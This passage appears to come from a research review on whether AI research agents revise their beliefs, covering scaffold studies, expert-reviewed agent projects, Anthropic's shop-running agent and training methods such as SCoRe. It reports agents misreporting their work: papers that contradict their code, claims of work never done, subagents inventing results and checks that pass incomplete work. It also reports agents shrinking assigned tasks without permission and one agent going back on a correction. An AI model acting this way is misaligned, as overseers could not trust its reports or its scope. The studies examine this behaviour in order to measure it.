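Histories from failed runs had the opposite effect. Agents that inherited nearly all of a failed run succeeded at most 12% of the time on the ion and molecule problems, but still succeeded at least 40% of the time when predicting material properties. This effect resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found, but here the agents could still run tests.

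Another possible explanation for the results on the ion problems is a shortage of material. The agent has a limited volume of solution, and replaying a failed run uses some of it, so an agent that inherits a wrong line of reasoning may also have too little left to test a better one.

### Requiring agents to state their beliefs

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) tests the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, a scaffold that requires an agent to record its changes of mind. The agent enters each hypothesis in a register with a probability that it is true, and can change that probability only by attaching evidence. It may declare a hypothesis supported once the probability reaches 0.8, or refuted once it falls to 0.2.

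The research question was which crystal structures a machine-learned model of atomic forces favors, and why. The agent could compute which structure the model favored for any one compound, but had to infer the general rule. GPT-5.5 attempted the task three times with the protocol and three times with an ordinary planning scaffold. Of the planning agent's labeled steps, 83% were tests and none were belief updates. Under the protocol, a belief update directly followed evidence 78% of the time.

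Much of this contrast comes from how Takahara and Mizoguchi counted. Under the protocol, a single tool call that attaches evidence counts as evidence, and also as a belief update if the probability changes. The planning agent had no such tool, so its belief updates counted only if GPT-5.5, which labelled the free text, found them there. The zero therefore means that the planning agent didn't state any belief updates, though it may have made some. The comparison covers only the process, so it doesn't show that the protocol led to better conclusions.

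Some models used the protocol better than others. On one task, GPT-5.5 proposed about 15 hypotheses per run and either reached a verdict on each one or gave a reason for shelving it. GPT-4.1 averaged four. In one run it proposed three and ran computations, but never linked the results to any of the hypotheses.

### Whether a stated update is a real revision

An agent could fill in the register to satisfy the protocol and still reach the conclusion it started with. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, doubts that a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer. In Science News, he compares the problem to that of a fitness trainer who asks for ten crunches over the phone, hears sounds of effort and can't tell whether anyone did the exercise.

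A change in what the agent does next would be one sign of real revision. On a question about how metal atoms arrange themselves in certain oxides, GPT-5.5 gave a textbook explanation a probability of 0.50, then lowered it to 0.14 after testing. It proposed a refined version at 0.58, which fell to 0.18. The model then moved to a different explanation, which became part of the final rule, so the lower probabilities seem to have affected its next steps.

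But the agent chose all these probabilities and also certified its own evidence as trustworthy. Every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended as supported. As Takahara and Mizoguchi point out, either the agent was confident only when it should have been, or it never tested the hypotheses it favoured hard enough. The first explanation has some support, because many of the hypotheses that started with high probabilities were refinements or combinations of ones the agent had already tested. Replacing some of the evidence with false results would help to decide between the two explanations.

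A more direct check is to remove the updates and see whether the answers get worse. Yu, Feng and colleagues did this in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026), using a scaffold called EpiCompass. Its agents look for hidden laws in simulated physics and chemistry, and each hypothesis is a formula that a computer can run. After every experiment, the scaffold reruns all the formulas on all the data so far and marks the conflicts. The model then divides probability among the hypotheses.

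| Test, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Full scaffold | Without belief updates |
|---|---|---|
| Enzyme reactions, accuracy | 79.0% | 67.9% |
| Altered laws of physics, accuracy | 60.9% | 57.7% |
| Simulated worlds, prediction error (lower is better) | 1.42 | 1.39 |

The updates seem to have helped in chemistry and, slightly, in one set of physics problems, but not in the other. The chemistry percentages fit a total of 81 runs, so the difference there is about nine runs, which could be chance. *EvoSCM* (2026) has agents build and revise an explicit causal model, and reports that the revised causal models carried over to other language models. That would be unlikely if the revisions were only for show.

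EpiCompass is also evidence against the idea that scaffolds hardly matter. It beat a plain ReAct agent on the main measure in all nine combinations of benchmark and model. On the altered laws of physics, it raised Gemini 3.7 Flash's score from 37.7% to 53.0%. Some of that gain came from generating several candidate hypotheses and from a final check rather than from belief updates.

### Evidence from newer models

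The three Corral models predate the leading models of 2026, and nobody appears to have repeated the coding on newer ones. The closest evidence uses other methods. Yu and colleagues sorted the errors in 243 runs by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on the altered laws of physics. The plain agent recognised a conflict with its evidence but failed to revise its belief in 15.7% of the runs, compared with 9.5% with EpiCompass. Neither figure is comparable with Corral's 71%, because this error category leaves out runs in which the agent had no reason to revise.

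*ULTRADISCOVERY* (2026) tests newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in an invented world where they start with a mistaken doctrine. Agents often rejected the doctrine without finding what should replace it. The benchmark scores discoveries in units called blocks. On average, agents gathered the evidence for 5.0 blocks but established only 2.9. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol requested ten interventions and corrected a confound in its own notes, but then extended its explanation beyond what its comparisons supported.

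## Long unsupervised projects reviewed by people

An expert has to judge whether a week of research was worth doing, because automatic scores can't measure that. The expert has to read the result, or at least decide in advance what a good result would contain. Two studies from 2026 used experts in these ways on projects lasting hours to days, and Anthropic has published its own account of an agent that ran a small shop for months.

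### Research questions from unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that were not yet public, and the papers' authors reviewed the results as they would a conference submission. The agents couldn't find the answers online, and the reviewers had already spent months on the same questions.

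One paper, called Personas in the study, is about whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other is about models such as TabPFN, which make predictions from tables of data. These models lose accuracy without warning when new data differ from their examples. The agent had to design a detector that raises an alarm when this happens and uses something special about how the models work.

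Each agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. It had six days, $3,000 for model calls, separate credits for graphics processors, and full web access. It could check its remaining time and money at any moment and start subagents, copies of the model with a clean context. One subagent acted as a reviewer and saw only the finished paper and a conference review form. The agents also had access to three outside AI reviewing tools.

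People intervened three times, to patch a fault in the scaffold, to extend the deadline from five days to six, and to ask for a more readable rewrite. None of these interventions included guidance on which approach the agents should take.

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, out of 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity, out of 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Significance, out of 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Originality, out of 4 | 3 | 2 |
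| Overall, out of 6 | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| Model budget left unspent | nearly two-thirds | 59% |

The agents handled the engineering well. They rented and repaired machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The researchers had encouraged them to use the whole budget, but each left more than $1,700 unspent. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

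The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. But a blind review would probably have reached the same verdict, because both papers broke the conference's page limit and the agents' own reviewer, which saw only the text, never recommended acceptance either.

### An approach chosen on the first day

The researchers had seen agents settle too early in pilot runs. They therefore required the agent to explore for 48 hours before it began writing, unless a subagent judged that it had explored enough, but this rule made little difference.

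The TabPFN agent considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly because of small experiments with artificial changes to the data. It then decided to write a paper arguing that no signal inside the model would help, and it never changed this plan, though more than 100 hours remained. The Personas agent dropped its planned main finding, that trained traits carry over to behavior outside the training, after one early test showed no effect.

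Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write in a separate essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, that both agents gave up their most ambitious targets within the first day and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. The agents ended up with their weakest ideas because they began with their boldest and rejected each one on thin evidence.

The agents began with positive claims and ended with negative ones, so their experiments did change their conclusions, which isn't quite what the sceptic predicts. But their choice of what to study and how to study it stayed the same after the first day.

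Some of the rejected ideas may also have deserved rejection. Viet Nguyen, lead author of the TabPFN paper, wrote in his review that, in his experience, the signals the agent tried don't work. He objected to the agent treating a handful of failures as proof that nothing of the kind could work.

The instructions may also have encouraged the negative paper. The agent had to hand in a paper and couldn't report that it had failed, so a negative paper was the easiest way to comply. But that doesn't explain why it stopped looking for alternatives with five-sixths of its time left.

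### Reviews that found the real faults

The agents revised their papers through about fifteen rounds of self-review, and no round ended in acceptance. The self-reviews were often right about why the papers weren't ready. Both the human reviewer and the agent's final self-review called the Personas traits "hand-picked". Nguyen called the TabPFN paper's main inference "a huge leap", and the agent's reviewer had already written that six failed statistics didn't establish that there was no advantage to find.

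The agents still reviewed their own work too generously, usually giving a "weak reject" where the experts gave a plain or strong reject. They also listed the fatal problems among many small ones and treated them all as about equally important. When one of the outside tools recommended accepting early drafts, both agents gave that recommendation too much weight and cited it in their final reports, although the other tools were much more negative.

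The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Nguyen praised the TabPFN paper for documenting its limitations thoroughly, and thought it overstated some of them. David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, observed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". This is almost pure elaboration, but it differs from the self-critique experiments in that the agent had a correct critique and the money and time to act on it, and still polished the paper instead of replacing the idea.

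Some responses were substantive, however. After a first review of 3 out of 10, the Personas agent ran stronger experiments. In one, it compared its method of steering the model with a rival method given the same training budget, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. The agent conceded this in the final paper. During the one-day extension, the agent spent nine hours testing a new method and reported that it failed.

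The TabPFN agent also corrected an error. A replication on a second model seemed to reverse its negative finding until the agent checked the statistics and found a mistake. That check protected its existing conclusion, so it is weaker evidence of open-mindedness. Subagents invented or misreported results in five cases, and the main agent caught all five, as its instructions required.

The agents therefore corrected individual results but not the plan that produced them. One explanation is that a faulty result contradicts something specific, such as a log or another run. A weak research plan has no such contradiction to find, and even if a reviewer calls it weak, the agent has to invent a better one. Another possibility is that the agents had too much of their own history in view. They could have handed the question to a subagent with no record of the failed attempts. This was a promising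 option, since Cai and colleagues found that fresh starts helped programming agents. But the agents rarely used subagents to start again, though they used them constantly for other jobs.

Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about the cause, and the logs are consistent with both of their explanations. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others blame what Kapoor and Narayanan call "epistemic lock-in", in which the agent can't use feedback productively.

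### The same question with another model

A poor scaffold could also have caused these failures. A fault in OpenClaw forced 14 session resets in the TabPFN run and five in the Personas run, and each reset erased some of the agent's context. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the resets mattered much, because the two papers were about equally poor.

A further check repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. If the agent stopped before its budget ran out, another copy of the model reviewed the agent's paper, and the software restarted the agent with the review.

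By contrast, this agent spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It tried different hypotheses for most of that time and began testing a candidate on a larger scale only when most of the budget was gone. It had a few hundred dollars left for writing. The finding was again negative, the experiments were too small to support it, and the work made no original contribution. However, this agent did find a dataset with real changes over time or place instead of artificial ones.

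The Opus agents explored too little and the GPT agent explored for too long, yet both produced a weak paper with negative results. The question may be part of the reason, since agents that honestly test ideas that don't work will report failure. Kirgis and colleagues describe the second paper's faults but give no scores from the original authors, so the comparison is less exact than the first two reviews.

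The study consists of five runs. Two of them were pilots without reasoning, and the researchers thought these too poor to send out for review. The lead researchers disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed. They published the expert reviews and many of the logs so that others can check their interpretation. Before the runs, twelve collaborators gave a median probability of 30% that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance.

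### Fifteen problems and up to five relaunches

Two research questions are too few to show how common these failures are. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) collected 15 open problems from ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, in fields such as plasma physics, quantum computing and materials science. The scientists proposed follow-ups to their own published or recent work and listed the conditions each follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents attempted all 15 problems, producing 135 submissions, each with a paper, its code and its experiment logs.

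The agents knew the conditions in advance and had no time limit. The conditions formed three tests: integrity (whether the paper honestly reflects what the agent did), completeness (whether it includes everything the scientist asked for), and sufficiency (whether the science meets the scientist's standard).

No submission passed all three. Of the 135, 114 failed on integrity, only one was complete and none was sufficient. The most common integrity problem, in 90 submissions, was a mismatch between the paper and its code. In 85, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work the agent had never done. The test doesn't measure intent, so some of these failures could be careless bookkeeping.

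The zero is partly due to strict grading. One missed item fails a whole test, so an agent that rarely misses an item can still fail most tests if the lists are long. With a threshold of 90% of the items, four of GPT-6 Astra's 15 submissions reached the scientists' bar, as did three each from Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The study's main weakness is that an AI, GPT-6 Astra, did the grading. It graded each submission four times, and an item counted as passed if at least three of the four grades agreed. To test the grader, Lee and colleagues asked the scientists to criticise three AI-written papers each, without telling them which agent had written which. The grader agreed with all 41 criticisms about whether a paper had met its goal, and with 83% of the broader weaknesses that the scientists raised and the criteria covered. But this comparison covers only faults that people had found,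 so it can't show whether the grader also fails work that an expert would accept. Lee and colleagues also didn't ask the scientists to compare the papers with their code, so the figure of 114 depends mostly on the AI grader.

### Three failures in the logs

Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 randomly chosen submissions and found three recurring habits. In 58, the agent accepted weak checks as proof that it had finished. In 34, it recognised that it had missed a requirement but wrote the shortfall down instead of fixing it. In 21, it replaced the assigned work with something smaller or easier without permission. (The draft gives the pool as 105 submissions, not 135, so part of this analysis may predate the final set.)

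A clear example of lenient checking comes from Claude Fable 5's work on a quantum algorithm. The agent planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two sizes of the quantum register, but the program it wrote to launch the experiments included those families only at the larger size. It then wrote a second program to check that every experiment had finished, using the list of experiments from the first. The checker reported "41/41" complete even though four planned experiments were missing, because they weren't on the list. The agent kept relying on this checker in later reviews and never compared it with the original plan.

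The test results in this example were accurate. All 41 experiments had finished. But the agent had asked the wrong question, and repeating the check could only produce the same answer.

GPT-5.6 Sol showed weak backtracking in a project on modelling the forces between metal atoms. The scientist wanted a method that would match an established one, ideally with at most half the training data, and that would also work on three other metals. Sol's method did better than the older one when both were trained on 80% of the data, but worse when both were trained on all of it. After trying many times to improve the method, Sol acknowledged that it had also missed the strict target for using less data and that it did worse on all three other metals. Sol then wrote the paper around these results and checked that its records were complete.

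A scientist who reported the same results after the same effort might have done nothing wrong, since no one has solved these problems before and nobody knows whether every target is reachable. Lee and colleagues accept negative findings and object only to the decision to stop. Their objection is somewhat convincing here because Sol had no deadline and its typical run lasted less than three hours.

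In the shadow evaluations, the Personas agent narrowed its own task. It planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours. The first gave some positive results early, so the agent dropped the other two and ended its exploration after five hours. Nobody had approved the smaller comparison. The researchers had asked for longer exploration to prevent this, and the agent had acknowledged the instruction at the start. The finished paper could describe its one method in detail without showing that it was the best of the three.

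### Whether further rounds changed the approach

Agents in *Into the Unknown* often stopped before finishing their work. Lee and colleagues therefore used a procedure that programmers call the Ralph Wiggum loop. Whenever an agent stopped, the software relaunched it in the same workspace and asked it to assess what was there. The loop ran for up to five rounds, ending early if the agent judged the submission complete.

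Under that rule, the agent decides when to stop, using the same judgement that failed in 58 of the 64 logs. If an agent believes a checker that reports "41/41", a relaunch lets it read the same report again. The extra rounds can help with visibly unfinished work, such as a missing chapter or a crashed experiment, but they don't give the agent a new standard for judging its approach.

The published grades cover only the final submissions, so they don't show how much each round contributed. The closest available evidence is Lee and colleagues' comparison of running time with quality. They used Somers' D, which is positive if longer runs tend to score higher and negative if they tend to score lower. For the same agent on different problems, Somers' D was −0.02 for integrity and −0.06 for the scientific criteria, both indistinguishable from zero. Harder problems probably take longer, though,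 which could hide a real benefit from extra time.

When different agents worked on the same problem, those that ran longer did worse, with values of about −0.3 for both measures. This mostly reflects differences in speed and ability between the agents. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro's median run took 19.5 hours and GPT-5.6 Sol's took 2.9, but Sol satisfied far more of the criteria.

The shadow evaluations provide firmer evidence for two projects, because the researchers followed the full logs. In those projects, later rounds changed the text and added experiments, one of which overturned a main claim, but no round led to a fundamentally different approach. It is not known whether this is also true of the 135 submissions.

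### Why some models did better

The models differed much more on integrity than the overall result suggests. The table shows how many of each agent's 15 submissions passed the integrity test and the share of individual items each agent passed.

| Agent | Integrity test passed | Integrity items | Items on the scientists' criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 98% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 89% | 75% |
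| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90% | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 67% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 65% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 60% | 67% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57% | 53% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54% | 44% |

None of GPT-6 Astra's submissions had a paper that disagreed with its code or numbers that contradicted the evidence, the two most common faults among the other agents. It was also the only agent to produce a complete submission.

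GPT-6 Astra was also the grader, running in the same Codex software, which is one reason for caution about its 11 passes. A model may approve work that resembles its own, or miss the mistakes it tends to make. The scientists checked the grader on papers from Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so their check provides no independent evidence about Astra's passes.

Favouritism can't easily explain the whole pattern, however. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 90% of the integrity items and Claude Opus 5 only 60%, although both ran in Anthropic's scaffold and had the same OpenAI grader. The study doesn't identify what about the newer model made its papers match its records so much better. It could be training that rewards accurate reporting, or more skill at keeping track of a large project.

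Agents with better records didn't always produce better science. GPT-6 Astra missed at least one required scientific target in 9 of its 15 submissions (60%), about the same rate as the other eight agents combined (74 of 120, or 62%). Astra satisfied more of the criteria overall, but its advantage was greatest where an agent can check a claim against its own files. Errors that can be caught this way are also the kind that agents in the shadow evaluations managed to correct. Reaching a new scientific target may require a different idea, which an agent doesn't get from comparing its paper with its logs.

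### A shopkeeper that brought back its discounts

Outside research, an agent's mistakes can show up as lost money. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and answered customers over Anthropic's chat system, while people restocked the shelves. It kept notes because the full history was too long for its context.

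The agent received a lot of outside feedback, including sales, payments and direct advice, but it didn't reliably use it. According to Anthropic, a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, and the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. Another customer pointed out that the agent was selling Coke Zero for $3 next to a fridge where the same drink was free. The agent didn't change the price or stop selling the drink.

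The agent's handling of discounts was the clearest test of whether it stuck to a correction. An employee asked why it offered Anthropic staff 25% off when they were nearly all of its customers. The agent called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced that it would simplify its prices and eliminate discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

The agent recognised the error and chose a sensible remedy only after a person raised the problem, and the remedy did not last. The agent may have lost the decision from its context, since Anthropic lists learning and memory among the main difficulties of this phase. It may also have given in to customers, who kept asking for discounts, since Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful made it too willing to agree. In either case, anyone who stopped reading the log on the day of the announcement would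 have thought the agent had corrected itself.

The agent did keep some changes. When an employee suggested taking advance orders for unusual items, it set up a service for them. Adding a service that customers want is probably easier than refusing them discounts, because their later requests encourage the agent to keep the service but abandon the refusal.

### What the second phase changed

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the next phase, in which newer models ran the shop, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. The agent also got better tools, which let it compare suppliers in a web browser, keep customer records and always see what it had paid for each item. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

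One of the most effective changes, according to Anthropic, was requiring the agent to check the price and delivery time of a new product with its research tools before quoting either. Its prices rose and its delivery times grew longer, but both became more realistic. The agent no longer had to remember an earlier lesson about selling at a loss, because the check was required for every order.

Anthropic also added a second agent, named Seymour Cash, as chief executive to set targets and approve financial decisions. Discounts then fell by about 80% and the number of items given away halved, but much of the generosity moved to refunds, which tripled, and store credits, which doubled. Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic says the shop may have become profitable despite Seymour, and notes that both agents ran on the same model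 and shared many of its blind spots.

The two sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". With no customers or outside information coming in, their conversation resembled the closed loops in the simulations. Stronger instructions eventually stopped this.

People continued to catch serious errors. Both agents were ready to agree a fixed price for onions to be delivered months later, until an employee told them that a US law from 1958 bans such contracts. Seymour then cancelled the plan. The agents could act on a correction, but neither had looked for the problem on its own.

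This comparison can't isolate what caused the improvement, because the models, tools and instructions all changed and the customers had begun to tire of pressing for deals. Anthropic was also describing its own product, and no outsider reviewed the full logs. The case is most useful for showing how an agent's correction can later fail, which a short experiment would miss.

### What a single prompt would have said

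Nobody asked the same models for a single-turn answer in any of these projects, so there is no comparison to test the sceptic's claim.

The TabPFN paper and Nguyen's score would be the same whether the agent had kept its high-probability answer or rejected it. If researchers had sent the question to Opus 4.8 a hundred times, without tools, and 80 replies had predicted that no internal signal would beat a general-purpose test, then the agent would have spent six days reaching its high-probability answer, with experiments added in support. If 80 replies had instead proposed a detector based on the model's attention patterns, the agent would have ended by rejecting its high-probability answer.

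Without first answers, nobody can calculate a recovery rate either. A rejected paper may have improved on a much worse plan or spoiled a good one. Both human authors found the early hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own first ideas, which hints that the work got worse between the proposal and the finished paper. But a hypothesis is much easier to praise than a complete study, so the two judgements aren't directly comparable.

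A single prompt also can't produce measurements that nobody has made. Comparing whole papers would therefore be unfair, but researchers could compare methods and conclusions. They could collect many single-turn plans for each problem and check how often the agent ended with the most commonly proposed method and the most commonly expected conclusion. For *Into the Unknown*, they could also save the workspace after every relaunch and grade each version with the existing criteria, to distinguish rounds that repaired the science from rounds that only extended the paper.

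## Experiments that train agents to revise

If language models revise badly only because their training never rewarded revision, then rewarding it should raise their chance of repairing an error, which is c in the transition model. A higher final score could come from better first attempts alone, so the test is whether c rises.

### Why examples of corrections weren't enough

The obvious way to teach revision is to show a model many mistakes along with their corrections. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition mathematics (*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). The model solved each problem and was then told to correct any errors, with the same instruction whether its solution was right or wrong. Before extra training, accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second.

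The researchers built two training sets. One kept only the cases where the model had turned a wrong answer into a right one, and the other paired wrong solutions with correct solutions to the same problem. The largest gain between attempts was 1.8 points. When they added pairs of correct solutions to the second set, to teach the model to leave good answers alone, no test problem changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

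One problem was that the trained models often copied their first attempt with trivial edits or none. Another was that the training examples contained the original model's mistakes. As training went on, the model got better at fixing stored examples of those mistakes, even on new problems, but worse at fixing its own. In VentureBeat's *DeepMind's SCoRe shows LLMs can use their internal knowledge*, Kumar says that such a model may lack the ability "to detect its own mistakes". Kang and colleagues later found that reflection data mostly improve first answers, which fits this well.

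Ordinary reinforcement learning had a similar problem. The first and second attempts both improved, but the gap between them didn't widen. A model can earn the full reward in training either by learning to revise or by getting the first answer right and repeating it, and the reward doesn't favour revising.

### Rewarding the second attempt

The team's remedy, SCoRe, trains in two stages. In the first, the model earns a reward only for a correct second attempt, while a strong penalty keeps its first attempts close to the original model's. Since it can't gain much by answering better the first time, it has to learn useful changes. In the second stage, both attempts earn a reward (r₁ and r₂, each 1 if right and 0 if wrong), and the model also receives a bonus for progress:

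bonus = α(r₂ − r₁).

With α = 2, for example, correcting a wrong answer earns 3 points in total, two right answers earn 2, two wrong ones earn 0, and changing a right answer to a wrong one loses 1. A model could exploit this by deliberately answering wrong first and then correcting itself. That doesn't seem to have happened on the mathematics problems, where first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% with or without the bonus.

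The table gives results for mathematics and for HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems on which the team used Gemini 1.0 Pro. The last two columns are calculated from the reported changes.

| Test and method | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, original model | 52.6% | 41.4% | 10% | 30% |
| Mathematics, fine-tuned on pairs | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11% | 7% |
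| Mathematics, SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 15% | 2% |
| Programming, original model | 53.7% | 56.7% | 17% | 9% |
| Programming, SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 32% | 6% |

On mathematics problems, the model's accuracy fell by 11.2 points between the first and second attempts before SCoRe training and rose by 4.4 points after it. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of wrong answers it corrected rose from 23 of 237 to 29 of 200. That increase could be chance, but it may also understate the improvement, because the errors left after better first attempts were probably harder to fix.

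The programming result is much better evidence that training can teach revision. After training, the model's first attempts were no better, but it repaired 25 of 78 wrong programs, compared with 13 of 76 before. It revised without test results or other outside feedback, though its training had relied on automatic checks of every answer.

SCoRe also did well in a comparison at equal compute, where Mirzaei's prompted methods had failed. Voting among 32 solutions per mathematics problem raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Drawing 16 solutions, revising each one and then voting raised it by 10.5 points.

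To isolate the effect of practising revision, the team trained another model on first attempts only. It had the best first-attempt accuracy, 61.8%, but lost 2.4 points when it revised. Leaving out either the first stage or the bonus roughly halved SCoRe's gain between attempts, but the difference is only about ten problems out of 500.

### Repairing failed tool calls

Agents usually have an advantage over SCoRe's models, because a failed tool call returns an error message. In *Failure makes the agent stronger*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) broke correct tool calls in one of four ways, such as corrupting an argument, and had a language model simulate the error. They then used reinforcement learning to train small open models to diagnose the failure and write a corrected call.

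Reinforcement learning raised the share of failed calls that Llama-3.1-8B repaired on its first try from 0.7% to 4.7%. The rate was 1.5% with a prompt asking for reflection and 3.2% after fine-tuning on examples. With five tries, reinforcement learning raised the rate from 6.8% to 26.4%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate rose from 2.4% to 9.3% with one try but only from 8.0% to 11.4% with five. As in the pass@k dispute, much of Qwen2.5-7B's gain may come from producing more often the repairs it could already find.

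These results show a rise in c only for planted errors of the kinds the models had practised on. A model that fixes mistakes it is given may still miss its own, judging by SCoRe's fine-tuning experiments.

### Recovery during long tool-use tasks

In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) studied the mistakes an agent makes naturally. They ran Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on the customer-service tasks of tau2-bench and on BFCL-v3, which tests sequences of tool calls over several turns. GPT-5.6 Terra read the logs and marked each step that was clearly wrong given what the agent knew at the time. A step counted as recovered only if the agent later acted to fix it and the log contained confirmation that the fix had worked.

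| Before training | BFCL-v3 | tau2-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one error | 79% | 96% |
| Steps that were errors | 16% | 29% |
| Erroneous steps later recovered | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| Runs with errors that recovered from all of them | 18.0% | 3.4% |

Over both benchmarks, the agent recovered from only 18.7% of its erroneous steps.

On tau2-bench, about 93% of runs ended with at least one unrepaired error, yet the model completed roughly a third of the tasks. If the two sets of runs are comparable, about a quarter of all runs succeeded despite an unrepaired error, so either some of the marked errors were harmless or the judge was too strict.

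ReflectPO gives an agent practice at recovering from its own failures. The agent first attempts each task eight times. The software looks for points where several identical attempts diverged and led to different outcomes. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compares a poor attempt with a better one and writes a hint about what to check or change. The software restores the environment to a point after the poor attempt's divergent steps, adds the hint to the latest tool output, and lets the agent continue. It does the same when an agent gets stuck in a loop.

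The recovered run earns credit according to how much it improved on the original:

credit = (reward after recovery − original reward) / σ, limited to the range from −1 to 1,

where σ is a scaling factor computed from the whole training batch. If the new run does worse, its actions become less likely. Before updating the model, the software deletes the hint from the transcript. The model therefore learns to take the recovery steps in the same situation without being told that anything is wrong.

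In one example, a user asked a trained agent to set a spending limit equivalent to 20,000 Chinese yuan. The agent requested the conversion and set the limit in the same step, so it entered 20,000 dollars. When the conversion came back as 2,857.14 dollars, the agent noticed that it had used the wrong currency and corrected the limit.

Training with ReflectPO raised the 8-billion model's average task score from 39.6 to 45.4, compared with 42.8 for the best rival method. Recovery improved much less. Reinforce++, the ordinary reinforcement learning method that Li and Cai built on, reduced errors but left recovery rates largely unchanged. ReflectPO reduced errors further and raised step recovery by 2.49 percentage points over Reinforce++, to roughly 21%. Among runs with errors, the share that recovered from all of them rose by 2.70 points. ReflectPO therefore narrowly passes the test, but most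 erroneous steps still go unrepaired.

Li and Cai also added the parts of the method one at a time. Reinforce++ raised the task score by 1.7 points, assigning credit more finely to individual actions added 1.9, and the recovery examples added 2.1. The examples clearly helped, but this comparison measures task success, not recovery. The hints also came from a stronger model, so the agent may have learned better actions in general. Giving it equally good hints before it made a mistake would help separate that effect from learning to recover.

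The small change under Reinforce++ is compatible with Zhu and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning helped agents most after mistakes. Zhu and colleagues measured task success after a planted error, while Li and Cai counted repairs of naturally occurring errors, and an agent can complete a task without repairing every error.

### Learning from the whole run

An agent in the middle of a search can't determine whether its current line of inquiry will succeed. *LoongReflect* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the completed run to teach the agent when to abandon a line of inquiry. The agent has two actions for this. One summarizes the evidence found, what is missing and what might be wrong. The other abandons the current line, removes its text from the context and leaves a short note about why it failed.

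The agents first learn these actions from examples generated by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. When that model gave a wrong answer, the researchers replaced the answer with a reflection and let the model continue, so making the examples required knowing the correct answer.

Reinforcement learning then combines two signals. The first comes from a teacher, a slowly updated copy of the agent that receives a diagnosis based on the full record of the run with the final answer hidden. The agent learns to match the teacher's word choices, but only in reflections and decisions to turn back. The second signal rewards the whole run for a correct final answer. If the two signals would change the model in opposite directions, the software removes the conflicting part of the teacher's signal.

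On seven question-answering benchmarks, the 3-billion-parameter agent averaged 46.2 on F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer. The best baseline, AgenticRAG-R1, averaged 33.6. With 7 billion parameters, the scores were 49.2 and 36.6. Removing reflection from the smaller agent lowered its average to 30.8, and removing the ability to turn back lowered it to 33.1.

Those drops may be weaker evidence for revision than they appear, because the agent without reflection scored about the same as it had before any training (30.3) and worse than AgenticRAG-R1. If the researchers removed reflection from an agent that had learned to depend on it, part of the drop reflects that dependence rather than the value of revision. The main text doesn't say whether they retrained the agent without reflection.

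The main text also doesn't report how often agents fixed wrong steps, so it can't show whether c rose. The gains suggest that other improvements mattered too. The larger agent beat AgenticRAG-R1 by 35 points on Natural Questions, where most questions need a single fact, but by only about 4 on MuSiQue, which requires several connected searches. If recovery from bad search paths were the main cause, the gain should have been larger on the multi-step questions.

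### Restoring the environment but keeping the lesson

Reflection can't undo an agent's actions, so it may not help once the agent has used up a material or deleted a file. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with Rollback-Induced Reflection, which changes the scaffold without training the model. The method therefore tests how well an existing model can revise under better conditions.

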